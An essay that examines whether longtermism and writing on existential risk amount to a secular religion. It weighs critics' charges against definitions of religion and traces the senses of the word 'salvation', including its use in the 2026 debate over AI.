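# Is Longtermism a Religion? The Word "Salvation" in Writing on Existential Risk

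## What longtermism claims and what the charge of religion says

Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority today. "Long-term" here means thousands, millions or even billions of years. Philosophers at Oxford named the view around 2017, and it developed within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort will do the most good. Critics often call longtermism a secular religion, meaning a set of beliefs and practices that works like a religion but has no gods. Some add that it has its own doctrine of salvation, and that talk of saving humanity brings a religious story about the purpose of history into what should be a debate about risk.

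### The view and its premises

The definition comes from William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism and later wrote the book *What We Owe the Future*. He discussed the term in a forum post, *'Longtermism'* (2019), and added two definitions to it in November 2021. One is the definition above. The other, of strong longtermism, differs only in replacing "a key moral priority" with "*the* key moral priority". A strong longtermist therefore puts the far future first, while someone who holds the weaker view can treat it as one large concern among several, such as global poverty or animal suffering.

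The argument for longtermism has three premises. First, future people count morally, and when someone is born is no better a reason to discount their suffering than where they are born. Second, there may be very many future people, because if humanity avoids an early end, nearly everyone who will ever live has yet to be born. Third, people alive now can predictably affect whether those people exist and how well their lives go. The third premise is the hardest to accept, since the effects of most of what anyone does today probably fade within a few generations. Longtermists therefore look for events whose effects would not fade, the most obvious being extinction, which is irreversible.

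In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, another Oxford philosopher, get from longtermism to strong longtermism largely by multiplication. If only a hundred trillion people (10¹⁴) are still to come, an action that cuts the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) saves 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶ lives in expectation. By this reasoning, the action is worth as much as saving a million people.

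That is a claim about which actions have the best results. Greaves and MacAskill also defend a claim about duty, that effects on the far future are the most important determinant of what we should do. A premise about stakes, given in the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, connects the two claims. It holds that when some actions have much better effects than all the others, require comparatively little sacrifice from the agent and violate no serious moral constraint, the agent should take one of them. The condition about moral constraints matters because critics fear that people will treat an enormous future as justifying almost anything.

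### Existential risk and the one-in-six estimate

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "existential risk" in 2002 and founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. The usual definition comes from his 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to bring intelligent life that began on Earth to an early end or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Humanity's potential here means the range of good futures still open to humanity and its descendants. If humanity survived forever under an unbreakable tyranny, it would still have lost that potential.

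The definition also leaves out disasters that most people would rank among the worst. Bostrom once described a collapse of global civilisation from which humanity could later recover as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". He was making a point about permanence, but his critics dislike the remark.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who founded effective altruism with MacAskill, estimated in his 2020 book *The Precipice* that there is a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. The figure drew headlines, and *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) recounts that the Australian politician Andrew Leigh later used it in a speech. The article's title is slightly inaccurate, because Ord's figure also covers outcomes in which people survive with their prospects permanently ruined. The estimate is Ord's own degree of belief rather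 than a measured frequency, since nobody has a sample of civilisations to count.

Most of the one in six came from AI that does not share human aims, a risk Ord put at one in ten. He put the risk from pandemics at one in thirty, and the risks from nuclear war and climate change at one in a thousand each. He made these guesses when the leading AI systems played board games and video games. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), he lowered his view of the climate risk because emissions were heading for the lower half of the standard scenarios and the UN's climate panel had narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes extreme warming less likely. He thought nuclear risk had gone up, citing the invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and the withdrawal of a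 foundation that had funded nearly half of all work on nuclear peace. He saw large changes in the risks from pandemics and AI, but no clear direction.

Ord offered no new figures in that talk, because he had rounded the old ones heavily and "none of them have moved that far". In an interview the following year, *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), he said the case for existential risk from AI, which he had called speculative in 2020, was now "certainly less speculative". He also thought AI was the greatest of the risks for this decade. One in six is therefore best read as a considered guess from 2020, and his assessment of the individual risks behind it has shifted since.

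### The critics and their vocabulary

Émile Torres, an American philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction, once identified as a longtermist and is now among the view's fiercest critics. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), an essay for the magazine Current Affairs, Torres calls longtermism "akin to a secular religion built around the worship of 'future value'". The essay's main objection is moral. Torres thinks that people who weigh present suffering against trillions of possible lives will care little about climate change and poverty, and might excuse atrocities. The disagreement is narrower than the essay's tone suggests. Torres agrees that we should care equally about people whenever they live, but rejects the further idea that creating new people is as good as saving existing people, along with a picture of the good future as space colonies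 full of simulated minds.

Torres also says that longtermism has a "secularised doctrine of salvation", a phrase taken from a sympathiser, Thomas Moynihan, who used it in his book *X-Risk* and, by Torres's account, meant it approvingly. Moynihan is a historian of ideas who wrote his doctorate on the history of human extinction as a concept and then worked with Bostrom's institute, according to Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*.

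Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements they regard as one family: transhumanism (improving human beings with technology), extropianism (an early and very optimistic form of transhumanism), singularitarianism (the expectation of runaway machine intelligence), cosmism (the hope of spreading mind through space), rationalism (an online community devoted to better reasoning), effective altruism and longtermism. Critics who accept this grouping can cite the hopes of transhumanists as evidence about longtermists, but defenders who reject it will ask for evidence that longtermism itself includes those hopes.

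Three words from theology and philosophy recur in the argument. Eschatology is a doctrine of the last things, including the end and outcome of history, such as the Christian teaching about the Last Judgement. Soteriology is a doctrine of salvation, covering what people need saving from, who saves them, and how. Teleology is explanation by purpose, and in this debate it means the idea that history has a goal. The Greek root *telos* means "end", and like the English word it can mean either a goal or a finish, which has helped people confuse the two.

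The dispute over "salvation" comes from two senses of the word. In the plain sense, salvation is rescue or preservation from a specific harm, as when a lifeboat crew saves a sailor. In the religious sense, it is final deliverance from a flawed condition into a promised better one, usually by a rescuer. Critics hear the religious sense. Torres points to longtermists who expect a friendly superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human being, to make all the other dangers manageable, and sees this as a god arriving by machine. The science journalist Adam Becker attacks a "religion of technological salvation" in his book *More Everything Forever*, though the targets named in Kritik Bakis' *Adam Becker; The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation* (2025) are technology magnates such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman, not the Oxford philosophers. The usual reply is that saving humanity just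 means preventing a catastrophe. Ord's language fits that reply, since he talks of putting out the current fires and then making sure that fire no longer poses a serious threat. But Bostrom's definition counts the loss of a great future as a catastrophe too. Saving humanity then means keeping that future open as well as keeping people alive, and a critic can fairly ask how much this differs from the religious promise of a better condition.

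### Likeness, descent and function

"Longtermism is a religion" can mean that it resembles a religion, that it descends from one, or that it does for its adherents what a religion does for believers. Critics switch between these charges, though evidence for one often doesn't support another.

To show that longtermism resembles a religion, a critic has to find features in it that religions typically have and ordinary secular commitments lack. Meetings, songs and hopes for a better world are not enough, because trade unions have them too. The blog post *longtermism seems like a religion* lists five similarities: longtermists make unfalsifiable claims, describe an unknowable future in vivid detail, believe that their own actions matter enormously, hold that the present world counts for little beside the one to come, and think that the end may be near.

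These comparisons are of uneven quality. The one about the present world fits strong longtermism much better than the ordinary kind. To show that both groups think the end is near, the blogger sets Ord's one-in-six estimate beside believers who think the world will *probably* end in their lifetime, but Ord's estimate leaves a five-in-six chance that no such catastrophe happens this century. The point about falsification is stronger. The same post's list of beliefs includes the claims that humanity is passing through a uniquely dangerous period and that it will last for billions of years if it avoids catastrophe soon. No one can test the second claim on any useful timescale. Estimates of present danger are at least partly open to evidence, and Ord changed his mind about the climate risk when the climate science changed.

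To support the charge of descent, a critic must trace how an idea passed from religious writers to longtermists, because two traditions concerned with how the world ends may well develop similar ideas independently. Even then, descent is an objection only if the religious source is the belief's only support. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, Moynihan calls this kind of objection "genealogical undermining", an attack on the rational standing of an idea by way of its non-rational origins. He thinks some descent is close to inevitable, because monotheism shaped European thought so much that secular people in general carry traces of it. If he is right, the charge is easy to make and probably applies to critics of longtermism too. The classic debate about such descent was between the German philosophers Karl Löwith and Hans Blumenberg, who argued over the idea of progress.

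The charge that longtermism functions as a religion is more about people than doctrines, so it calls for evidence about whether the view gives longtermists meaning, comfort and a community, whether they hold it more firmly than their reasons warrant, and whether they punish doubt. Ideally someone would survey them and compare the answers with those of, say, climate campaigners or members of a political party. The blogger claims that longtermism "functions similarly to a secular religion" but then argues mostly from similarities in doctrine. Torres comes closer by offering testimony, reporting that three colleagues withdrew from joint work under pressure from longtermists after Torres published a critique, and that others have sent in several dozen accounts of troubling experiences in the movement. That is some evidence of intolerance, but people with bad experiences are the ones most likely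 to write to a prominent critic, and plenty of secular organisations also put pressure on their critics.

Even if a critic established all of this, longtermism could still be true. Many eighteenth-century Quakers opposed slavery out of religious conviction, in language from scripture, and found fellowship in the cause, and they were right that slavery was wrong. The blogger grants this point and explicitly declines to infer from longtermism's likeness to a religion that it is false.

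Refuting longtermism requires showing that one of its premises is false or that an inference fails, and philosophers have tried to do this. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical work, lists studies of whether the view still holds for someone who is averse to risk or who accepts a person-affecting ethics, on which an outcome can be better only by being better for particular people. Greaves and MacAskill also address the worries that we are clueless about the very long-run effects of our actions and that their argument relies on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Deciding whether longtermism is a religion would not settle any of these questions.

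The charges do have some bearing on how far to trust Ord's estimate. Nobody can check his one in six the way they can check a multiplication, so a reader who adopts it is relying on his judgement. If a longing for history to have a meaningful ending had distorted that judgement, the number would deserve less weight, but we can't tell from the charge alone how much less, or whether the true figure is higher or lower. Moynihan suspects this sort of distortion in himself. He ended *X-Risk* with thoughts on a possible final triumph of intellect over nature, and he now believes he may have been stretching a sensible idea to meet a religious need.

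## Whether longtermism fits the definitions of a religion

Scholars have never agreed on how to define religion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion* quotes the theologian Paul Griffiths, who thought discussions of the subject were more confused than the Tower of Babel. Most proposed definitions are of three kinds. Substantive definitions identify religions by what people believe in, such as gods. Functional definitions identify them by what they do for people, such as holding a community together. Family-resemblance definitions count anything that has enough of the typical features of religions. Whether longtermism qualifies depends on which kind of definition a critic uses, and on whether the critic is judging the doctrine alone or the effective altruism community in which it developed.

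Under most substantive definitions of religion, "secular religion" is close to a contradiction, so using the phrase means taking a side on what counts as a religion. Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, was bothered enough by descriptions of longtermism and effective altruism as secular religions to write about them. Her *New blog post on secular religion* (2023) introduces an article on why the distinction between a religion and a secular religion matters, written to "exorcise some linguistic semantic bugbears".

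### Gods and unseen orders

In 1871 the anthropologist Edward Burnett Tylor proposed "belief in spiritual beings" as a minimal definition of religion. He wanted it to cover Hindu and ancient Athenian gods as well as the Christian God, and to stop Europeans from calling other peoples too primitive to have a religion. Longtermism does not meet this definition, since none of its three premises requires belief in such beings.

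Most effective altruists don't believe in spirits either. In the *EA Survey 2022*, which 3,567 people completed, 79.81% of respondents were atheist, agnostic or non-religious, about the same as in 2019. In a smaller survey of readers of LessWrong, the rationalist community's main web forum, 129 of the 183 people who answered the question on religion called themselves atheist and not spiritual, and nine were committed theists (*2022 Survey Results*). These surveys covered effective altruists and rationalists rather than longtermists specifically, and the respondents volunteered, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

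A critic could turn the figures round and say that a movement full of unbelievers is just where one would expect to find a substitute for religion. To test that idea, someone would have to compare effective altruists with people of similar age and education outside the movement, and ask how many in each group had lost a faith. The religious minority is awkward for the idea too. Those people apparently manage to be effective altruists and keep their religion, which is easier to understand if effective altruism isn't a rival one. (It isn't decisive, since many Japanese people combine Buddhism with Shinto.)

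A well-known problem with Tylor's definition is that some forms of Buddhism don't involve gods. The anthropologist Melford Spiro therefore concluded that Theravada Buddhism was not a religion, adding that this was no insult. Most scholars have preferred to widen the definition. The psychologist William James wrote in 1902 that religion is the belief that there is "an unseen order" and that our supreme good lies in adjusting ourselves harmoniously to it. This definition seems more helpful to the critics, since longtermists do believe that a vast future, which nobody can see, should guide what we do now.

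The future is unseen only because it hasn't happened yet, whereas James presumably meant something that no observation could ever reveal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, however, that he never explained why his definition wouldn't also include an economic or political order. Later writers ruled such orders out. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz required a conception of "a general order of existence", something fundamental and all-pervading like karma or the Dao, and he classed rituals without one as secular, however strongly people felt about them. The philosopher Kevin Schilbrack uses the word "superempirical" for things that nobody can observe and that are not the product of anything observable. He chose it to include Allah and the Dao but exclude nations and economies. Future generations would be the children of observable people, and even a superintelligent machine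 would be the product of observable things, so neither is superempirical.

The best candidate for something superempirical in longtermism is probably value itself. Torres's Current Affairs essay describes longtermists as worshipping "future value", and some moral philosophers think that facts about value lie outside the natural world. Longtermists can accept this view but don't have to, because someone who thinks that values come from human attitudes can still care about the far future. If believing in objective morality made a view religious, a great deal of ordinary ethics would be religious too, including the belief that torture is objectively wrong and much of what critics say against longtermism.

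### Community and ultimate concern

Functional definitions suit the critics better. The sociologist Émile Durkheim defined a religion in 1912 as a system of beliefs and practices that unites people in a single moral community. The theologian Paul Tillich proposed in 1957 that a person's religion is whatever ultimate concern organises their values. Neither definition requires belief in anything unusual, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary.

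By Durkheim's test, longtermism alone is not a religion, because someone can read Greaves and MacAskill, accept their argument, and never meet another longtermist. The effective altruism movement comes much closer. Manidis and Qureshi's *Rented Virtue* lists its "quasi-religious features" as a clear doctrine, demanding standards, shared language and institutions, and an apocalyptic urgency that comes from existential risk and longtermism. Critics can also point to Giving What We Can, which Ord launched with MacAskill in 2009 and which asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. The pledge clearly resembles a tithe. Effective altruists also hold regular conferences, run student groups, and recommend a few books to newcomers, including *The Precipice* and *What We Owe the Future*.

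The pledge is the most striking of these, but it is poor evidence about longtermism. Ord and MacAskill set it up to fight poverty in poor countries, about eight years before anyone used the word "longtermism", and a member can keep it for life by paying for mosquito nets. The books aren't scripture in any strong sense either, since Ord has publicly revised parts of his own. And while Torres thinks effective altruism is too much like a religion, Manidis and Qureshi criticize it for being too little like one. They think it lacks the one thing that makes a religion work, which is forming people over a lifetime through practice, community and discipline.

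Durkheim's own wording is also stricter than the summary. In *The Elementary Forms of Religious Life*, he says that the beliefs and practices must concern sacred things, which people set apart and surround with prohibitions. The obvious candidate in longtermism is humanity's potential. But longtermists estimate what it costs to reduce existential risk by a small amount and compare the result with what the same money would do against malaria. People don't usually treat a sacred thing, such as the Eucharist, this way. Some longtermists may well revere the human future, but their method encourages them to put a price on it.

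Strong longtermism comes closer than ordinary longtermism to meeting Tillich's test of ultimate concern. An ordinary longtermist may give other priorities equal weight, so the view doesn't make the far future an ultimate concern. Strong longtermism ranks moral reasons, but a person can accept that ranking without organising their whole life around it. Greaves and MacAskill's argument about duty covers only actions that require comparatively little sacrifice, whereas Tillich thought that an ultimate concern demands total surrender. Particular people may still give longtermism that role, but showing this would require evidence about how they live.

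### Torres's move from Christianity to longtermism

Torres's own life is the best-known evidence of this sort. In an essay for the New Statesman, Torres describes growing up in a religious community that expected the Rapture, when God takes believers up to heaven, to happen any day. Many of the adults thought that Bill Clinton was the Antichrist, and his election in 1992 terrified the young Torres. After reading the Book of Revelation, Torres always closed the Bible, for fear that Satan would read the prophecies and learn how God planned to defeat him. Torres had lost this faith by the early 2000s, and a few years later found in longtermism what looked like a scientific answer to the same questions about where humanity is going. "Longtermism was my religion after I gave up Christianity", Torres writes. The main difference from Christianity was that people would have to build paradise themselves.

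This shows that such ideas can serve as a religion for someone, but it is less clear that longtermism did so here. The word "longtermism" didn't exist in the 2000s, and Torres describes being attracted to the prospect of becoming an immortal being in a utopia that spans galaxies. Those are transhumanist hopes. Torres has also told the story that way in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), where transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". Someone could accept all three premises of longtermism without sharing those hopes, expecting to die at 80 and hoping only that their great-grandchildren avoid a nuclear war.

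Drawing conclusions from a convert's story is difficult for another reason. The online book Meaningness notes that people often grow up Christian and then switch to militant atheism, passionate communism or dogmatic rationalism, sometimes several times over. It attributes this to the systems being "functionally interchangeable", since all of them promise that life has a definite meaning. If so, Torres's history may be better evidence of what an evangelical childhood leaves people wanting than of the nature of the belief system they adopt afterwards.

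Torres's main worry doesn't depend on whether longtermism is called a religion. When reading about utopian movements that turned violent, Torres kept finding both a vision of a future with almost unlimited value and the belief that good ends can justify terrible means. Since a political party could have both and a religion could have neither, asking whether longtermists reason this way would be more useful than asking whether they have a religion.

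### Nationalism, sport and climate activism

The standard objection to functional definitions is that they count far too many things as religions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that scholars have used them to classify nationalism, capitalism, Marxism, celebrity fandom, white supremacy and anti-racism as religions. Climate activism would qualify at least as easily as longtermism, since it unites people in a moral community, gives many of them a purpose that organises their lives, and has marches, vows and well-known texts. The supporters of a football club may have a stronger community than either. Some functional definitions even make religion universal, because every society needs something to hold it together, but its universality is then "not a discovery but a product of one's definition".

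Functional definitions also exclude some surprising things. By Durkheim's and Tillich's standards, a Thai villager's wearing of an amulet against forest spirits isn't religious practice, because the amulet neither creates a community nor expresses an ultimate concern. A critic who relies on these definitions has to accept that they may count a football crowd as religious but not the villager's use of the amulet.

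None of this proves that functional definitions are wrong. Tillich knew how broad his own definition was, and used the nation and worldly success as examples of ultimate concerns. But if longtermism is a religion only in the sense that nationalism and climate activism are, calling it one gives nobody a special reason to distrust it.

The critic's best answer is that longtermism performs these functions to an unusual degree. In the comments on *longtermism seems like a religion*, one reader agreed that the view can affect people psychologically as a religion does, but wasn't sure how it compared with non-religious sources of meaning. A reply suggested that longtermism encourages a "fanaticism and mysticism" that concern about the climate does not, because longtermism's claims are so hypothetical and its stakes so overwhelming. That could be true, and someone could investigate it, but so far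 it rests on one commenter's impression of the two movements.

Meaningness suggests replacing the word "religion" here with "eternalism", meaning any system that promises definite answers about the meaning of life and so inspires fervent commitment. This avoids a pointless argument about whether a religion can exist without gods. But the new word may not fit longtermism either. Longtermists do offer an answer to what matters most, but academic longtermists attach probabilities to theirs, so they offer less certainty than some other systems do.

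### Counting the features

The third approach goes back to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that games share no single feature, only overlapping likenesses like those within a family. The same may be true of religions. Scholars often take their list of features from Ninian Smart, a historian of religions who described seven dimensions of religious life. On these dimensions, much of longtermism's resemblance to a religion comes from its community.

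| Smart's dimension | Longtermism as a doctrine | The effective altruism community |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrinal and philosophical | Premises and a conclusion about priorities | Shared books and forums, with open dispute |
| Narrative and mythological | At most, a story of danger followed by a long future | The same story, often in more vivid form |
| Ethical and legal | A claim about what we should do | Norms about giving and careers |
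| Ritual | None | Pledges and conferences, but no worship |
| Experiential and emotional | None required | Purpose, hope or dread for some members |
| Social and institutional | None | Charities, research groups, student societies |
| Material | None | Offices and books, but no holy places |

The longtermist community has features that fit nearly all of Smart's dimensions of religion. A trade union would too, because the dimensions describe components of religion that most human institutions largely share. Spiro pointed out that any institution includes beliefs, values and actions.

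A family-resemblance test therefore needs a threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, only as an illustration, a test with five features: belief in superempirical beings or powers, ethical norms, rituals of worship, a belief that taking part benefits the participants, and a sense of being a distinct community. Under this test, anything with at least three features counts as a religion, something with two is at most a "quasi-religion", and something with one is unremarkable.

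Longtermism as a doctrine meets only one criterion on the list, ethical norms. The effective altruist community seems to meet two, since its members also see themselves as a distinct community. A critic might add benefits to participants, because some longtermists hope that a friendly superintelligence will cure ageing in time for them to enjoy it, and a score of three would make the community a borderline religion. But this hope isn't part of longtermism, and the cure would presumably work just as well for people who had taken no part in the movement. Climate activists also score two, while nationalists arguably score four, because they hold ceremonies at flags and war memorials and expect protection from the nation. If belief in something superempirical is essential, as some scholars insist, none of these is a religion.

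The blogger behind *longtermism seems like a religion* said in the comments that longtermism has "some quasi-religious aspects". That is a fair description of the movement, but it is too strong for the argument in Greaves and MacAskill's paper.

### The blogger's five likenesses

The post compares longtermism to religion on the basis of unfalsifiable claims, vivid descriptions of the unknowable, enormous stakes, a devalued present and an imminent end. None of these features appears in Tylor's definition, in Durkheim's or on Smart's list. They fit evangelical Christianity very well, but many other religions lack some of them. Most Jews and Hindus, for instance, don't expect the world to end in their lifetimes. The seventeenth-century writer Edward Herbert made a similar mistake when he looked for the beliefs common to all religions and came up with something very like Protestantism. If the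 blogger's comparisons hold, they show that longtermism resembles one particular kind of religion.

In response to the complaint about unfalsifiable claims, a commenter replied that species suffer population crashes and extinctions all the time, and asked why humans should be an exception. Assuming that we will survive is also a claim about the future, so "survival is not automatically a privileged hypothesis". This is a good reply on extinction, but it doesn't support the more ambitious claim, also on the blogger's list, that a surviving humanity will create a world vastly more valuable than ours. The same commenter said that people could reject that claim and still worry about extinction, since even a thousand more years of ordinary life would include some 400 billion people.

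As an example of vividness, the post quotes a passage from *What We Owe the Future* in which MacAskill asks readers to recall the best moments of their lives, such as falling in love, and suggests that the best days of future people could be hundreds of times better. MacAskill says "perhaps", and he argues from experiences people have had, which most descriptions of heaven don't do. The complaint still has some force, because detail makes a story more believable even though each added detail makes it less likely to be true. A reader moved by the passage may become more confident about the far future than the evidence justifies.

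The post compares longtermists to Christians who think that converting someone saves that person from eternal torture. Both groups believe that their actions matter enormously, but so did the officers at the controls of nuclear missiles during the Cold War, and they were right. The size of the claimed stakes therefore tells us little until we know the reasons for believing in them.

The evidence that longtermism devalues the present is that Ord and MacAskill used to urge people to give to the global poor and now mostly promote work on pandemics and AI safety. But preparing for a severe pandemic is weak evidence of treating people alive today as unimportant, since they would be among the first to die in one. Religious predictions that the world will soon end have a long record of failure, but whether that record counts against Ord's estimate of existential risk is a separate question.

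The blogger wants people to notice longtermism's religious appeal so that they can reason about it more carefully, but doesn't treat any of this as showing that the view is false. The blogger later conceded in the comments that credible extinction risks would justify enormous spending even if humanity had only another 75 years, and such spending is most of what people who work on existential risk are asking for.

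### Religion in the AI debate of 2026

Several writers made the charge again in 2026, mostly about artificial intelligence. Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, criticises "the Singularitarians". He compares Elon Musk's prediction that money won't matter in 2036 to a preacher announcing the millennium while passing round the collection plate. He also cites Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who popularised the idea of a technological singularity. Neither Musk's forecast nor Vinge's is a premise of longtermism.

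Kahn's third piece of evidence is a 2003 paper by Bostrom on whether we live in a computer simulation. Bostrom wrote that the beings running such a simulation would be "like gods" to the people inside it, and that they might reward or punish those people in an afterlife. These simulators are the nearest thing to gods in the work of any leading longtermist, and somebody who tried to please them would come close to meeting Tylor's definition of religion. Kahn reads the paper as arguing that we probably live in a simulation, but Bostrom concludes only that at least one of three things is true: civilisations nearly always die out before they could run such simulations, they nearly always choose not to, or we are almost certainly in one. The idea also fits badly with longtermism. If our simulators might switch us off just as we become technologically advanced, a possibility Bostrom raises and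 Kahn quotes, we have less reason to expect a long future.

An essay in the religion magazine ARC is further still from longtermism. In *We Want AI to Kill Us All*, Rensin (2026) draws on Freud and later writers on suicide to argue that people secretly long for a superior being to judge and destroy them, and that we will build God ourselves if he won't come down and do it. Rensin is writing about humanity in general, and his main example is Sam Altman of OpenAI. Longtermists spend their careers trying to prevent what Rensin thinks everyone wants. He could answer that they are in denial, since he says people usually deny such fantasies. But then nothing they did could count as evidence against his theory, which would make it as unfalsifiable as critics say longtermism is.

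Maréchal (2026), writing about money and power in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, objects that SpaceX attracted investors partly by claiming that the technology industry is about to create a superintelligence, which she describes as an "omniscient and omnipotent" being expected to solve all of humanity's problems. The magazine VICE asked Johan Eddebo, a religious scholar who has worked on AI and law, a similar question. Drachman (2026), in *Is AI Becoming the World's New Religion?*, introduces that interview with worries about doomsday predictions and machines replacing artists. At a debate covered in The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026), Singler compared the singularity to the Rapture, with superintelligence in God's place as the rescuer. She said that she was questioning how people describe the risks, not whether AI is dangerous.

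These criticisms concern hopes and fears about AI, so they apply to longtermism only if it shares those hopes and fears. Torres says it does. In the Religion News Service article, Torres calls the whole TESCREAL bundle a secular religion that promises immortality, an end to suffering and "a heaven in the literal heavens". On this account, people who want to halt AI and people who want to speed it up share a faith and are having a "clash of eschatologies". Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, agrees and likens the two sides to denominations.

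Some of the supposed believers disagree with each other. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in April 2026, the investor Marc Andreessen accused those who warn of extinction of running an "apocalypse cult". Andreessen, who wants AI to develop fast, is himself an alleged member of the religion. His accusation alone doesn't refute Torres, because Christians have also denounced each other. But Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, told Religion News Service that the two sides differ over basic facts. Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many of the people he attacks think it could kill everyone. Brennan's earlier essay in Asterisk, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, defines the seven movements one by one, and its definition of longtermism doesn't require anyone to want to live forever or settle other planets.

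The philosopher Seth Lazar calls the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" and says it ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres replies that the movement is dangerous enough to justify some anger, and points to real connections. Several of Anthropic's founders and some of its early funders had ties to effective altruism, and Altman has credited the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in advanced AI. These facts are good evidence that the groups share people and money, but they don't show that a longtermist at Oxford shares Musk's view of the year 2036.

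## What "salvation" means and how writers on existential risk use it

The English word "salvation" comes from the Latin verb *salvare*, to save, a relative of *salus*, which meant health, safety or welfare. When Cicero wrote that the *salus* of the people should be the highest law, he meant the safety of the Roman state. Christians writing in Latin used the same words for deliverance from sin, but they kept the older sense too. In the Latin Bible, the disciples wake Jesus during a storm and beg him to save them (*salva nos*) because they think they are about to drown. So when a writer on existential risk talks about saving humanity, readers can infer very little from the verb about which sense the writer means, and even the noun "salvation" isn't conclusive.

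### Four parts of the religious sense

Senses of "salvation" can differ in what threatens people, what awaits them afterwards, who rescues them, and whether the rescue is final. When volunteers in a lifeboat save a sailor from drowning, he returns to his old life and could still drown later. On a traditional Christian view, Christ saves people from sin and death, they receive eternal life with God, and the rescue is final.

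Many Buddhists hope for a final release from suffering without expecting a saviour to bring it about. A secular writer who promises a permanent end to human misery therefore comes close to the religious sense of "salvation", even if people have to achieve it entirely by themselves.

### Cohn's five marks

The British historian Norman Cohn made the best-known attempt to list the features of a religious hope for collective rescue. He had interrogated members of the SS in Vienna after the Second World War. According to CDAMM's *Norman Cohn*, an entry in an online dictionary of apocalyptic movements, he came to think that many totalitarian crimes could not have happened without "ideological fanaticism". He looked for its precursors in *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957), a history of medieval sects. The "millennium" is Christ's thousand-year reign on earth, which the Book of Revelation foretells,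 and scholars use "millenarian" or "millennial" for hopes of this kind in any tradition.

The encyclopedia article *New Religious Movements* quotes Cohn's definition of millenarian salvation from the 1970 edition of his book. It is collective, because the faithful enjoy it together; terrestrial, because it happens on this earth; imminent, because it comes soon and suddenly; total, because it brings perfection and not just improvement; and miraculous, because supernatural powers help bring it about.

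Ordinary longtermism clearly has only one of these marks, since the future longtermists care about would happen in this universe, if not necessarily on this planet. It also looks collective, but Cohn was describing a salvation for the faithful. CDAMM's *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* says that early scholars typically meant the survival and vindication of a select group. A programme to deflect asteroids protects everybody, including people who oppose it. This difference matters because Cohn's main worry was the urge to purify the world by killing people who supposedly embodied evil, and that urge depends on dividing people into the righteous and the wicked.

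Torres would reply that longtermists also make distinctions between people. The Current Affairs essay quotes Nick Beckstead, who wrote in his 2013 doctoral thesis that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because richer countries innovate more and their workers produce more. Many people will find that repellent, but Beckstead is comparing the side effects of saving each life, and he doesn't think anyone deserves to perish for wickedness or unbelief.

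Longtermists' views differ in whether they have the marks of imminence and totality. If the catastrophe Ord describes does not happen this century, people will still have the world they had before. Torres describes others who think that a friendly superintelligence would suddenly bring a new age of security and flourishing. The change they hope for is total, or nearly total, and it is also imminent for those who expect such a machine soon.

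The fifth mark ought to rule longtermism out, but scholars have loosened it. *New Religious Movements* replaces "supernatural" with "superhuman", largely because of groups that believe in flying saucers and think that everything will happen according to natural law. The members of Heaven's Gate, who killed themselves near San Diego in 1997, expected to board a "mother ship" and receive new extraterrestrial bodies. A superintelligent machine would be superhuman more or less by definition, so it might count. But Heaven's Gate believed that the aliens already existed and were in touch with a chosen few, whereas engineers would have to build the machine and might fail. On a generous count, the hope for an imminent friendly superintelligence has perhaps four of the marks. The premises of longtermism that Greaves and MacAskill defend have one, or two if "collective" can mean everybody.

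The same article describes a kind of millennialism that looks closer to work on existential risk. In "avertive apocalypticism", a prophet predicts destruction but adds that people can prevent it by converting, living morally and following certain spiritual practices. In the late 1980s Elizabeth Clare Prophet, the leader of the Church Universal and Triumphant, taught that her followers could prevent nuclear war by reciting "decrees" that called on ascended masters for protection. Nuclear war was a real danger then, and diplomats were trying to prevent it too. Secular warnings also say that disaster will come unless people act, so it was the decrees that made hers religious.

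Researchers on existential risk noticed the likeness long before Torres did. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, includes a chapter on the subject by James Hughes, *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*. Hughes (2008) defines millennialism as the expectation that a perfect world will replace this one and that a redeemer will cast down the evil and raise up the righteous. He sees the same impulse in revolutionary socialism and fascism. Hughes makes the comparison to help people judge risks more accurately. He argues that millennial habits of thought can make people overestimate or underestimate a danger and become fatalistic about reducing it, and that researchers who know about these habits will find it easier to separate a well-grounded estimate from the hopes and fears around it.

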